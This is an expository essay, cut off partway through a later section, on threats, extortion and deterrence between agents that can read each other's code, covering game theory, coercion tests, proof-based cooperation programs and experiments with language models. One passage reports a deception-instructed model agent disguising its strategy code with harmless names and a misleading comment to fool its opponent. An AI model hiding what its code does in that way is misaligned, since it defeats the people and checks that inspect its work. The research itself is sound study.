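# Threats and demands between agents that can read each other's code

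## What a threat is, and what changes when agents can read each other

A threat is a demand with a declared intention to do harm if the other party refuses. Robbers, trade unions, litigants and nuclear powers all make threats. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, began analyzing threats in the 1950s. They mostly assumed that no party can read another's mind. Someone making a threat can talk, or act in ways that make the threat more credible, but the other party still has to guess whether they would carry it out.

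An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or a piece of software. When two agents are computer programs, each can read the other's code before acting and see the rule the other will follow. Each can therefore check whether the other is committed to punishing refusal or to never giving in. It is not obvious who gains from this, because the agent that makes a demand (the threatener) can prove that it will carry out its threat, and the agent that receives the demand (the target) can prove that it will not give in.

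### The threat game

A game with two players and four outcomes is enough to show the difficulty. The target pays or refuses, and the threatener harms the target or leaves it alone. Each player's payoff measures how good an outcome is for that player. Payment moves 4 units of payoff from the target to the threatener, and harm lowers the target's payoff by 8 and the threatener's by 1. The table lists the threatener's payoff first.

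| | Threatener leaves target alone | Threatener harms target |
|---|---|---|
| **Target pays** | 4, −4 | 3, −12 |
| **Target refuses** | 0, 0 | −1, −8 |

One action dominates another if it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Refusing dominates paying for the target, which gets 0 rather than −4 if the threatener does nothing, and −8 rather than −12 if the threatener does harm. Doing nothing dominates doing harm for the threatener, which gets 4 rather than 3 if the target pays, and 0 rather than −1 if the target refuses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing only its own action. Since each player has an action that is best whatever the other does, the only equilibrium here is for the target to refuse and the threatener to do nothing, which gives both 0.

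That result assumes that neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. In a real threat, the target answers the demand first and the threatener then responds, so the threatener can plan to harm the target only if it refuses. A target that expects this plan pays, because paying gives it −4 and being harmed gives it −8. The threatener collects 4 and has no reason to change its plan, so (4, −4) is a second Nash equilibrium. But once the target has refused, harming it gives the threatener −1 and leaving it alone gives 0, so a threatener that is still free to choose will leave it alone. Game theorists rule out equilibria that rely on a plan a player wouldn't carry out by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point the game could reach, a condition called subgame perfection. Only (0, 0) meets this condition, and a target that can follow the reasoning refuses.

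A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other side can hold it to when it plays its best response. The target can hold the threatener to 0 by refusing. The threatener can hold the target to −8 by doing harm whatever the target does, since the target's best response is then to refuse and keep the 4 it would have paid. A target that pays gets −4, which is 4 better than its minmax payoff. The threatener can use that difference to extract payment if it can convince the target that refusing will lead to harm.

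### Making the harm believable

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1980) says the distinctive feature of a threat is that the threatener has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. The threatener does have an incentive to bind itself in advance, because the more certain the harm is to follow a refusal, the less likely the threat is to need carrying out. Schelling prefers the word "warning" when the speaker would want to do the thing anyway. For example, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, while telling him that one will shoot is a threat.

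The binding is a commitment, a restriction on one's own later actions that one cannot undo, and it may depend on what the other agent does. In the threat game, the threatener needs to remove its option of doing nothing after a refusal. Schelling describes how people do this. They stake their reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or delegate to someone who is paid to carry out the threat and bears none of the resulting losses. A driver who speeds up until he cannot stop leaves the other driver with what lawyers call the last clear chance to avoid the crash.

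A forfeit is the simplest kind of commitment. The threatener deposits a sum that it loses if the target refuses and the threatener then does nothing. Doing harm after a refusal lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so any forfeit above 1 makes harm the better choice. A target can likewise deposit a sum that it loses if it pays. But against a committed threatener, paying leaves the target 4 better off than refusing, so only a forfeit above 4 will hold it to its refusal. Forfeits between 1 and 4 therefore help only the threatener. Schelling works through a larger matrix in which a penalty of a certain intermediate size also helps only one player.

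He also rejects a view he finds in Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions*, that a threat is plausible only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. The threat game supports him. Suppose harming the target cost the threatener 20 instead of 1. If the threatener has truly bound itself, the target still has to choose between −4 and −8, so it still pays. The threatener's own cost does determine how strong the binding must be and how much the threatener loses if the target refuses anyway, by mistake or out of stubbornness.

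The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a lecture on the same problem in Boston on 10 March 1959, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). In his game, the victim resists or complies, and the threatener accepts or punishes. Ellsberg argues that a threat is inherently implausible because carrying it out would harm the threatener or be irrational, so the threatener's whole task is to make it plausible enough. He gives four ways to do this: the threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up forfeits, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. The last includes actually being irrational, and his example is Hitler.

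How plausible is plausible enough? Another lecture in the series supplies a measure. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, considers a government that must either wait or launch a nuclear strike, and that attaches some probability to the other side's striking first. The critical risk is the probability at which the two choices come out equal. Write *w* for the payoff from waiting when no attack comes, *l* for the payoff from waiting when one does, and *s* for the payoff from striking. Waiting is worth (1 − q)w + ql when the probability of attack is q, and this equals *s* when

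q = (w − s) / (w − l).

The target of a threat faces a choice of the same form, with refusing in place of waiting and paying in place of striking. Here w = 0, l = −8 and s = −4, so the critical risk is 4/8. The target does better by paying only if it thinks the probability of harm is more than one half. The threatener therefore does not have to convince the target that harm is certain. Ellsberg's last two techniques can work because a target that only suspects the threatener is mad may still put the risk above one half. The threatener can also lower the critical risk by asking for less. The critical risk is 2/8 for a demand of 2 and 7/8 for a demand of 7.

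This calculation assumes that a target who pays will not be harmed. If the target thinks that harm will follow payment with probability r, then paying is worth −4 − 8r and refusing is worth −8q, so the target should pay only if q exceeds r by more than one half. If the threatener would do the harm regardless, the target has no reason to pay. A threat therefore usually includes a promise not to do the harm if the target complies, and the target must believe that promise too. In Schelling's example, the authorities cannot bring a spy out of hiding just by swearing to hunt him down whatever it takes; they must also promise immunity to those who come forward.

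Threats between people work far more often than we would expect from the bare game. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the philosopher Anderson attributes this to differences in power. If the threatener can easily do great damage, the target would be unwise to risk much on the assumption that the threatener is strictly calculating. Reputation helps too, because a threatener who lets one refusal pass will find the next target harder to move. Bluffers benefit from both. A man with an imitation gun can rob people because other men have used real ones. Anderson observes that if bluffing became common enough, it would use up the credibility that all threats share, and sincere threats would fail too.

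### What inspection changes

All of these devices work by changing the target's estimate of q. If the target can read the threatener's complete program, and that program is the one that will run, the target can look up q instead of estimating it. It is 1 or 0, depending on what the program does after a refusal, or whatever probability the program uses if it randomizes. The target can look up r in the same way. Bluffing is then impossible, and a threatener with no reputation is as credible as one with a long record. Anderson remarks that powerful people often make threats without having decided what they will do if the target defies them. A program has to return some action for every input, so it must specify a response to defiance.

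Readable code changes the target's position as much as the threatener's. Schelling advises the target to commit itself before the threatener does, and he notes that people have long built such commitments into ordinary equipment. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and the lock. Police officers with numbered, unerasable ticket books can write down the licence number before they speak to the driver, who then has no reason to threaten them. A target without such equipment can be out of reach when the message comes, or too stubborn to take it in, but Schelling warns that this must be evident before the threatener commits. If it becomes evident only afterwards, both sides are certain to lose. A target with readable code doesn't need a sign, because the threatener can read the line that makes it refuse. It also doesn't need a forfeit of more than 4 to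 hold it to its refusal, so the threatener loses the advantage that forfeits gave it.

Game theorists study this situation as a program game. Each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program takes the other player's program as input and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs as in the original game. If the threatener submits P and the target submits Q, the threatener's action is P(Q) and the target's is Q(P).

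Four very simple programs show what this does to the threat game. On the threatener's side, *Peaceful* leaves the target alone whatever it reads. *Punisher* works out what the target's program will do, and does harm if the answer is "refuse". On the target's side, *Refuser* refuses whatever it reads, while *Payer* searches the threatener's text for the rule that defines Punisher, pays if it finds the rule and refuses if it does not. (Payer only looks for the rule and does not run it, so the two programs do not end up simulating each other for ever.)

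| | Target submits Payer | Target submits Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener submits Punisher** | 4, −4 | −1, −8 |
| **Threatener submits Peaceful** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The original game had one equilibrium, but this one has two. If the target submits Payer, the threatener's best choice is Punisher, and against Punisher the target can do no better than Payer. If the target submits Refuser, the threatener's best choice is Peaceful, and against Peaceful the target has no reason to change. Each pair is a program equilibrium, at least while only these four programs are available, because neither player gains by submitting a different one. Inspection makes successful extortion stable, which it was not before, without removing the outcome in which nobody pays.

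The players can now also reach the worst outcome. Their programs can read each other, but the players choose which programs to submit at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. A threatener may submit Punisher, hoping to meet Payer, while the target submits Refuser, hoping to meet Peaceful. The programs will then read each other perfectly, but Refuser will still refuse and Punisher will still carry out the threat, so the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 8.

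### Telling threats from offers

Refuser is a crude program because it would reject a fair price for bread as readily as a robber's demand. An agent that means to resist threats but still trade has to tell the two apart, and it can't do so from the payoffs after a demand. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion occurs and succeeds, points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade. If the threatener does harm, the payoffs are (−1, −8), and if the target pays, they are (4, −4). Paying therefore leaves the threatener better off by 5 and the target by 4, compared with the harm being done. There are at least four accounts of what, outside that comparison, makes the deal extortion.

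Four cases show how the accounts differ. A robber demands a wallet at gunpoint. A mortgage lender demands the monthly instalment and will repossess the house if the borrower stops paying. A flatmate who has always done the cleaning says she will stop unless the other flatmate gives up the larger bedroom. A state announces that it will answer any attack with a devastating strike.

The most familiar approach compares the target's position after the demand with a baseline, which is its position had nobody made the demand. Anderson traces this approach to the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. In Anderson's account of Nozick's conditions, the coercer announces a consequence to influence the target, and the target gives up some action at least partly because it now believes that the action would leave it worse off than complying. The baseline is needed to distinguish this from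 hard bargaining. A bookseller who asks an outrageous price for a first edition also "threatens" not to hand it over, but he leaves the buyer no worse off than before he spoke.

Steiner turned the comparison into an ordering, which Stevens reports and disputes in *Coercive Offers*. A proposal is an offer if complying is better for the target than refusing, and refusing is no worse than hearing no proposal. It is a threat if hearing no proposal is better than complying, and complying is better than refusing. In the threat game, the target gets 0 with no proposal, −4 from complying and −8 from refusing, so the demand is a threat. Stevens objects that a proposal can be an offer even if the target would do better to refuse it. He is surely right, since a poor offer is still an offer, but the objection is weaker against Steiner's account of threats.

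Choosing the baseline is the harder problem. The robber's case is easy, because the victim would otherwise have walked home with the wallet. The lender's case depends on which baseline we use. Compared with never having a mortgage, the loan contract leaves a borrower who pays better off, while a borrower who defaults loses the deposit. Steiner calls this mixture of threat and offer a "throffer". Compared with staying in the house without paying, the lender's letter is simply a threat. In the flatmate's case, the answer depends on whether the other could count on the cleaning or it was a favour renewed each week. The state is threatening an attacker that would have won territory and now faces ruin if it goes ahead, unless the baseline is what the attacker has a right to do. Many philosophers define the baseline by rights, but an agent that adopts their definition needs a theory of rights before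 it can answer a demand.

**The coercer's power.** Anderson thinks accounts of this kind focus on the wrong party. He argues that a child with a water pistol can meet all of Nozick's conditions for the coercer, and that the power behind a demand explains why the other party gives way. On his own account, a demand is coercive if the person making it has the power to harm or disable the other and uses that power to constrain what the other does. Force and violence are the central examples. The robber qualifies. The flatmate almost certainly does not, since Anderson does not count trivial threats as coercion. The lender probably qualifies, because although Anderson does not discuss lenders, he ranks economic power close behind force, and a lender with a court order can also call on bailiffs.

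The state certainly coerces people, by Anderson's account. He considers a police officer who stops a robber by pointing a gun and making a demand of his own. The officer does nothing wrong, yet Anderson holds that he coerces the robber. Otherwise, Anderson argues, it would be hard to explain why a state may forbid private groups from using the same technique to enforce good causes. An advantage of his test is that one can apply it without first settling who is in the right. But it doesn't settle whether an agent should pay. It picks out demands that are hard to resist, and the agent had better meet some of those, including the lender's.

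**A reputation for refusing.** Under one proposal from decision theory, a demand is extortion if the target would be better off being known to always refuse such demands, and a trade if it would be better off being known to accept them. In the threat game, a threatener that knows the target will refuse can expect −1 from a committed threat and 0 from keeping quiet, so it keeps quiet and the target gets 0 instead of −4. People gain in the same way if robbers know that they never hand anything over. A lender is trading, because someone known never to repay can't get a mortgage. The flatmate could be doing either. If she would go on cleaning for someone she knew would never give in, her demand was extortion. If she is tired of cleaning and would stop anyway, it was a trade, because a reputation for refusing would lose the other flatmate a chance to buy her help.

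The test has two weaknesses. First, it counts some hard bargains as threats. A buyer does better if sellers know that he refuses any deal that gives them nine tenths of the gain, even though such a deal would still leave him ahead. Second, its result depends on when it is applied. Against a finished Punisher program, a reputation for refusing lowers the target's payoff by 4, because Punisher harms targets that refuse. The reputation helps earlier, while the threatener is still deciding whether to submit Punisher or Peaceful in light of the target's likely program. When code is readable, one can learn how a finished program responds to refusal by running it, but applying the test to the earlier decision requires a judgement about why the program's author wrote it.

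**Loss from carrying out the threat.** The last test uses the threatener's payoffs as evidence of that reason. A demand counts as a threat on this test if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than never making the demand. In the threat game, the threatener would be worse off by 1. A robber who shoots faces a murder charge, and he could have taken the wallet more quietly. A lender who repossesses recovers much of the money, and so does better than a lender who never asked for it. The flatmate's case depends on whether she minds the dirt more than the work. This test is the easiest of the four to apply if one can read the other agent's payoffs. It usually agrees with the reputation test, because an agent that loses by carrying out a threat has no motive to make it to a target that will not give in.

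The two give different answers if the threatener profits from the harm in some other way. A gangster who burns down one shop so that ten others keep paying may gain more than he loses, and on a narrow reading of the cost test he is then not threatening the first shopkeeper. An agent that can rewrite its own preferences could even make itself enjoy doing harm, so that it loses nothing by carrying out its threats and they look like warnings. A careful target would have to ask what the agent would have wanted had it never expected anyone to respond to pressure, which again requires a judgement about motives.

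| | Baseline | Coercer's power | Reputation for refusing | Cost of carrying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Robber** | Threat | Coercive | Threat | Threat |
| **Mortgage lender** | Mixed, or a threat, depending on the baseline | Probably coercive | Trade | No threat |
| **Flatmate** | Depends on whether the cleaning was owed | Not coercive | Depends on whether she would stop anyway | Depends on how much she minds the dirt |
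| **Deterring state** | Threat, unless rights set the baseline | Coercive | Threat, if it strikes back only to deter | Threat, if striking back only adds to its losses |

The test of reputation comes closest to what an agent needs when choosing a rule for answering demands, because it directly checks whether refusing benefits the agent. The cost test is a workable substitute when motives are hard to read. Neither test needs a theory of rights, and both clear the lender of making a threat, which Anderson's test does not. Both give an awkward result in the last row.

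### Deterrence

Deterrence fits the threat game, with the deterring state as the threatener and the would-be attacker as the target. Payoffs are measured relative to an attack that goes unanswered. To "pay" is to call off the attack, so the attacker gives up the 4 units it hoped to win and the state saves 4. To "refuse" is to attack. The harm is a retaliatory strike, in which the attacker loses 8 and the state loses 1 more on top of what it has already lost. Every number in the threat game carries over, and so does the problem of credibility, because once the attack has happened, the state does better not to retaliate. Ellsberg said that influencing another's choice by threats is coercion, whether one calls it blackmail or deterrence.

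An agent that refuses all threats but makes threats to protect itself therefore has a problem. Its threats would not work on a copy of itself, and, judging by the payoffs alone, any reason it has to expect others to give in is also a reason for it to give in to them.

It could appeal to rights after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a long tradition that allows the state to coerce people in order to prevent private violence and coercion, and most people would say that a would-be attacker who is deterred has lost nothing that belonged to it. But the parties have to agree on what belongs to whom. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as normal and saw the Soviet deployment as a provocation. The Soviet government considered it normal for a great power to station missiles on an ally's soil, as the United States had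 done in Turkey. Each could regard its own threats as deterrence and the other's as extortion. If two programs were written with these different baselines, both would refuse the other's demands and both would carry out their threats.

Another way out is to rely on harm that the state would want to do anyway. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes fending off an assault from making someone afraid to assault you. Troops who can hold a border will fight for it once an attack begins, because fighting then serves the state better than giving way. Announcing this in advance is a warning in Schelling's sense, and the cost test does not count it as a threat. In a 1957 article that Schelling quotes, John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, hoped for a shift toward this kind of defense. If the countries around the Soviet Union and China could defend themselves against a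 conventional attack, an aggressor would have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war itself, and less would depend on the American threat of massive retaliation. Schelling comments that the United States could not find, or could not bring itself to trust, a persuasive way to commit itself to that threat against certain kinds of aggression.

An agent with readable code can easily commit itself. But defence of the kind Dulles wanted is expensive and not always possible, and a state that relies on punishment instead still faces an attacker whose code is also readable. If the state reads that code and finds that the attacker is Refuser, it can retaliate and get −1 or let the attack pass and get 0, which is the same choice the robber has.

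## What reading code makes enforceable

Payer, the target's program in the four-program table above, searches the threatener's text for Punisher's rule. Researchers have studied three more careful ways for one program to use another's code: compare it with a text the program already stores, run it to see what it does, or search for a proof of what it will do. They mostly used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In Critch's (2016) *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium of the ordinary game is mutual defection, which gives (1, 1), although both players would prefer (2, 2).

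### Comparing texts

The simplest of these programs cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent's text is identical to my own text:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

A player can submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) named this program CliqueBot and traced it to McAfee and Howard, who each described it in the 1980s. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. The players don't need to trust each other or expect to meet again.

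The weakness is that the texts must match exactly. Adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the code runs. Critch notes that they also defect if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would then have to judge each of them in advance.

### Running the other program

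A program that judges its opponent by behavior could simulate the opponent and copy its action. But if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Oesterheld's 2019 solution gives the program a small probability ε of cooperating without running the simulation.

```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent on my own text
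        do whatever it did
```

When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends when one of them draws the ε case and cooperates. With ε at 0.01, the chain is 99 simulations long on average. Each program then copies the choice of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate and get 2. A player who always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, which averages less than 2 as long as ε is below one half.

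Rewording the code makes no difference to this program, and it can run an opponent that nobody knows how to interpret, such as a large neural network. It does not extend easily to three players, because each simulation would then start two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) show in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with ε at 0.1 such programs would have at most a one in nine chance of ever finishing. They fix this by having each program draw a random depth for itself and then control the random numbers it passes on, so that every program it simulates has a smaller depth.

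### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues introduced FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Critch studied a version that gives up after checking all proofs of up to *k* characters.

```
FairBot(opponent):
    search all proofs of up to k characters
    if one proves that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to wait for the other to move first, which suggests that both searches would fail. Critch says that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists have tried this question in front of him, and all of them got it wrong at first.

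The reason is Löb's theorem, which applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if *p* is provable, then *p* is true", it can also prove *p*. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first applying the theorem to FairBot. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second one does. The following argument ignores the limit on proof length.

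1. Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. So if A is provable, B is true, and if B is provable, A is true. The system can prove this from the code.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. Therefore, if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The system has now proved this sentence too.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

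Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.

The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Let *p* stand for "A and B". Logicians can build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then *p*". Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then *p*", and it can also prove that L is provable, since it can check the proof. It can therefore prove *p*, and by step 4 *p* is true. So if L is provable, *p* is true. This is what L states, so we have proved L, which means that L is provable and *p* is true.

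The same reasoning doesn't lead to mutual defection, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and has no rule for acting on a proof of defection.

Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch proved a version for proofs of limited length, and it covers programs that different people wrote in different ways, provided each cooperates on finding a short enough proof that the other will. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) has since checked this theory in Lean, which verifies proofs mechanically. For some of the paper's results, Lean has verified only that they follow from a particular answer to an open question about proof length.

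FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It uses a slightly stronger proof system for the second proof. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

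These programs are hard to use outside mathematics. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that in a 2013 tournament that let arbitrary programs read each other's source, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### The folk theorem

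CliqueBot makes one outcome of one game stable, and Tennenholtz proved that the same method works in every game. As Cooper and colleagues state his theorem, players can reach a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if they can produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, at random if necessary, and each player gets at least its minmax payoff. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, after a similar result about repeated games. Barasz and colleagues list others for programs that read each other, including one that Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet published in 2010.

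The proof for two players generalizes CliqueBot. The players agree on a pair of programs, each of which checks whether the other player's program is the agreed one. If it is, the program plays its part in the intended outcome. Otherwise it holds the other player to its minmax payoff, so neither player gains by changing programs. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because a program that ignores the other's text can secure that much.

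This proof relies on exact comparison, so it is just as fragile. Cooper and colleagues asked how many of the same outcomes programs could reach by simulation alone. If the programs can read a common sequence of random numbers, they can reach every outcome that gives each player strictly more than its minmax payoff, including outcomes that require the players to randomize together. They can reach fewer outcomes if they have only private random numbers.

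One of the paper's examples shows why. One player holds 3 and can keep it or send it to a second player, in which case it doubles to 6. The second player can keep all 6, or keep 2 and return 4. Suppose the first player's program simulates the second player once and sends the money if the simulated player returns its share. The second player can submit a program that is greedy with probability *q*, drawn afresh on each run. The money then arrives with probability 1 − *q*, and the second player expects

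(1 − q)(2 + 4q).

This expected payoff is 2 for an honest player (q = 0) but 2.25 at q = 1/4. A player who sometimes cheats gains because the simulation can show an honest choice before the real run makes a greedy one. If the first program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are honest, the expected payoff becomes (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never more than 2, so honesty is stable.

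Extra simulations don't always solve the problem. In another of the paper's games, three pirates can share 30 gold pieces equally, or any of them can try to run off with 14. To stop a runaway, both of the others must hire a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9. The folk theorem allows an equilibrium in which each pirate gets 10. But without shared random numbers, the two honest pirates cannot be sure to catch the runaway at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs relying only on simulation can make the equal split stable.

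Timing matters in these games because the effect of one player's action depends on what the others do at that moment. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's action, average payoffs depend only on how often each action is taken. For such games, Cooper and colleagues show that simulation with private random numbers again reaches every outcome strictly above the minmax payoffs. The threat game is one of these games because payment and harm each change the payoffs by the same amount whether or not the other happens.

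### Extortion as an equilibrium

The threatener's minmax payoff is 0 and the target's is −8, so the folk theorem allows an equilibrium at (4, −4). The first section gave one, but only among four programs. Bluffing is also possible again if the target reads carelessly, as Payer does with its easily fooled text search. A threatener could copy Punisher's rule into a comment and leave the target alone whatever happens. Payer would still pay 4, and the threatener would avoid the loss of 1 that Punisher suffers against Refuser.

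The target can close this gap by comparing the threatener's whole program with Punisher's and paying only if the two are identical. Suppose the players can submit any programs that are sure to finish. Against Punisher, a target that pays gets −4, one that refuses gets −8, and one that randomizes gets something in between. Against this target, Punisher gets 4, while any other threatener program is refused and gets at most 0. Neither player gains by changing its program, so extortion is an equilibrium here, although it was not one in the ordinary game.

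The folk theorem allows worse outcomes too. If the target pays with probability *p* and suffers harm with probability *h*, the threatener gets 4p − h and the target gets −4p − 8h. The payoff pairs that meet both conditions form a four-sided region with these corners.

| Target pays with probability | Threatener harms with probability | Threatener's payoff | Target's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
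| 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 | −8 |
| 2/9 | 8/9 | 0 | −8 |

In the third row, the target always pays and is still harmed half the time. It keeps its program because any other would make the harm certain. In the last row, even the threatener gains nothing, but it would do no better by changing its program, because the target would then stop paying.

Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can do better when they can read each other's code, but the target in the threat game gets 0 in the ordinary equilibrium and cannot get more in any program equilibrium. The two payoffs in the threat game add up to −9h, so the new equilibria either transfer value from the target to the threatener or destroy value.

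The threatener can also demand more than 4. If it demands *x*, the target gets −x by paying and −8 by refusing, so any demand up to 8 can be part of an equilibrium, though at exactly 8 the target is indifferent. The next table extends the earlier one to two sizes of demand. Each threatener program either makes no demand or does harm unless it receives a fixed sum. Each target program pays any demand backed by such a rule, up to a ceiling.

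| | Target pays nothing | Target pays up to 2 | Target pays up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No demand** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Demand of 2** | −1, −8 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| **Demand of 7** | −1, −8 | −1, −8 | 7, −7 |

The three equilibria lie on the diagonal. One is peaceful, and in the other two the threatener demands exactly as much as the target will pay. Harm occurs only below the diagonal, where the threatener demands more than the target will pay and the two programs belong to different equilibria, as Punisher and Refuser do.

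Such a mismatch does more damage in the threat game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two CliqueBots written in different languages fall back to (1, 1), the same payoffs the players would have received without reading any code. Mismatched programs in the threat game end at (−1, −8), while players who could not read each other's code would have ended at (0, 0).

These results don't require exact comparison. Suppose the threatener's program leaves the target alone with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the target and does harm if the simulated target refuses. Refusing then carries an expected loss of 8(1 − ε), so the target does better to pay any demand below that amount. With ε at 0.1, the threatener can extract up to 7.2.

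Programs that search for proofs can sustain extortion too. If "cooperate" means "pay" for the target and "leave the target alone" for the threatener, then FairBot is a capable threatener, since it does harm unless it can prove that the target pays. PrudentBot is a discerning target, since it pays only if it can prove both that the threatener will leave it alone and that the threatener would harm Refuser. The theorem that these two programs cooperate holds whatever we call their outputs, so here the target pays and the threatener does no harm, which gives (4, −4). The threatener can't get more than 4, and a target that refused FairBot would get −8, so this too is an equilibrium.

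PrudentBot also refuses Peaceful, which poses no danger, and a rule hidden in a comment would not fool it. But it pays any FairBot, whatever programming language the bot is written in. A target that reads code better is better protected from bluffs, but it also pays more reliably when a threat is real.

### Language models that read and write programs

Language models can read code that is too messy for formal proof, and several recent experiments have let them play games in which players can read each other's code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand a strategy from its code. They asked twelve models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and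 class names removed, and 84.2% with almost every name in the code scrambled. Models did worse on programs that use randomness. The question resembles asking what a threatener will do if the target complies. A target also needs to know what happens if it refuses, which this test didn't cover.

The researchers then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. The two sides played ten matches in each of ten runs, and before each match the model saw the opponent's previous program. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, players collected coins on a grid, and a player who took a coin of the opponent's color gained 1 point, but the opponent lost 2. The researchers instructed some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive where it helped.

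The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. Programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, when the model adapted mostly by rewriting its own program between matches. One deceptive agent planned to disguise a program that predicted its opponent's next move by using harmless names and a comment that called it a slightly improved simple rule. This could fool a reader that trusts names and comments, such as Payer. The results with scrambled names suggest that good models rely on them less, although nobody had written those programs to mislead.

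In another experiment, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, a looser version of CliqueBot. The two sides wrote their programs separately. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed a round of mutual cooperation. This looks much sturdier than exact comparison, but some of the cooperation may have come from the history of play rather than the code, because the prompt also suggested falling back on tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

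Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best reply to it, then revise the reply using game results and error messages. The players took turns doing this. In three small games where both always receive the same payoff, they reached the best outcome almost at once, even though one game gave each player 11 for the best pair of actions and −30 for some near misses. In a harder task, where two players had to gather food together on a grid, results swung widely from one revision to the next. The model read the opponent's code while writing, but the finished program did not. When both players act at the same time, such a program cannot make harm depend on whether the other player complies, so it cannot be used to make a threat.

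Glass uses nine strategies written in plain language instead of code. For every pairing, Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money equally or keep it all. The winner was Mirror, which shares with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always shares and the one that always takes came last. When Mirror meets itself, its rule allows either sharing or taking. The model chose sharing by judgement, whereas two FairBots reach the same outcome by proof. Every strategy except the one that always shares kept all the money when paired with the one that always takes.

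That is the closest any of these experiments comes to punishment, and the punisher profits from it by keeping the whole sum. Defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma also gives a player a higher payoff in that round, and the players in Lin and colleagues' games have no conflict of interest. None of the three studies tested a threat like Punisher's, which leaves the threatener worse off if it is carried out.

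## When the reading is partial or unreliable

The equilibria in the last section assume that each program reads the other without error. A real reader may misjudge long code, see only part of it, or see a version its owner has since replaced. Some of these errors barely weaken a threat, and others remove it.

### A small chance of misreading

A player who moves first can often gain by committing to an action, because the second player has to adapt to it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the second player's observation of the first move eliminates this gain.

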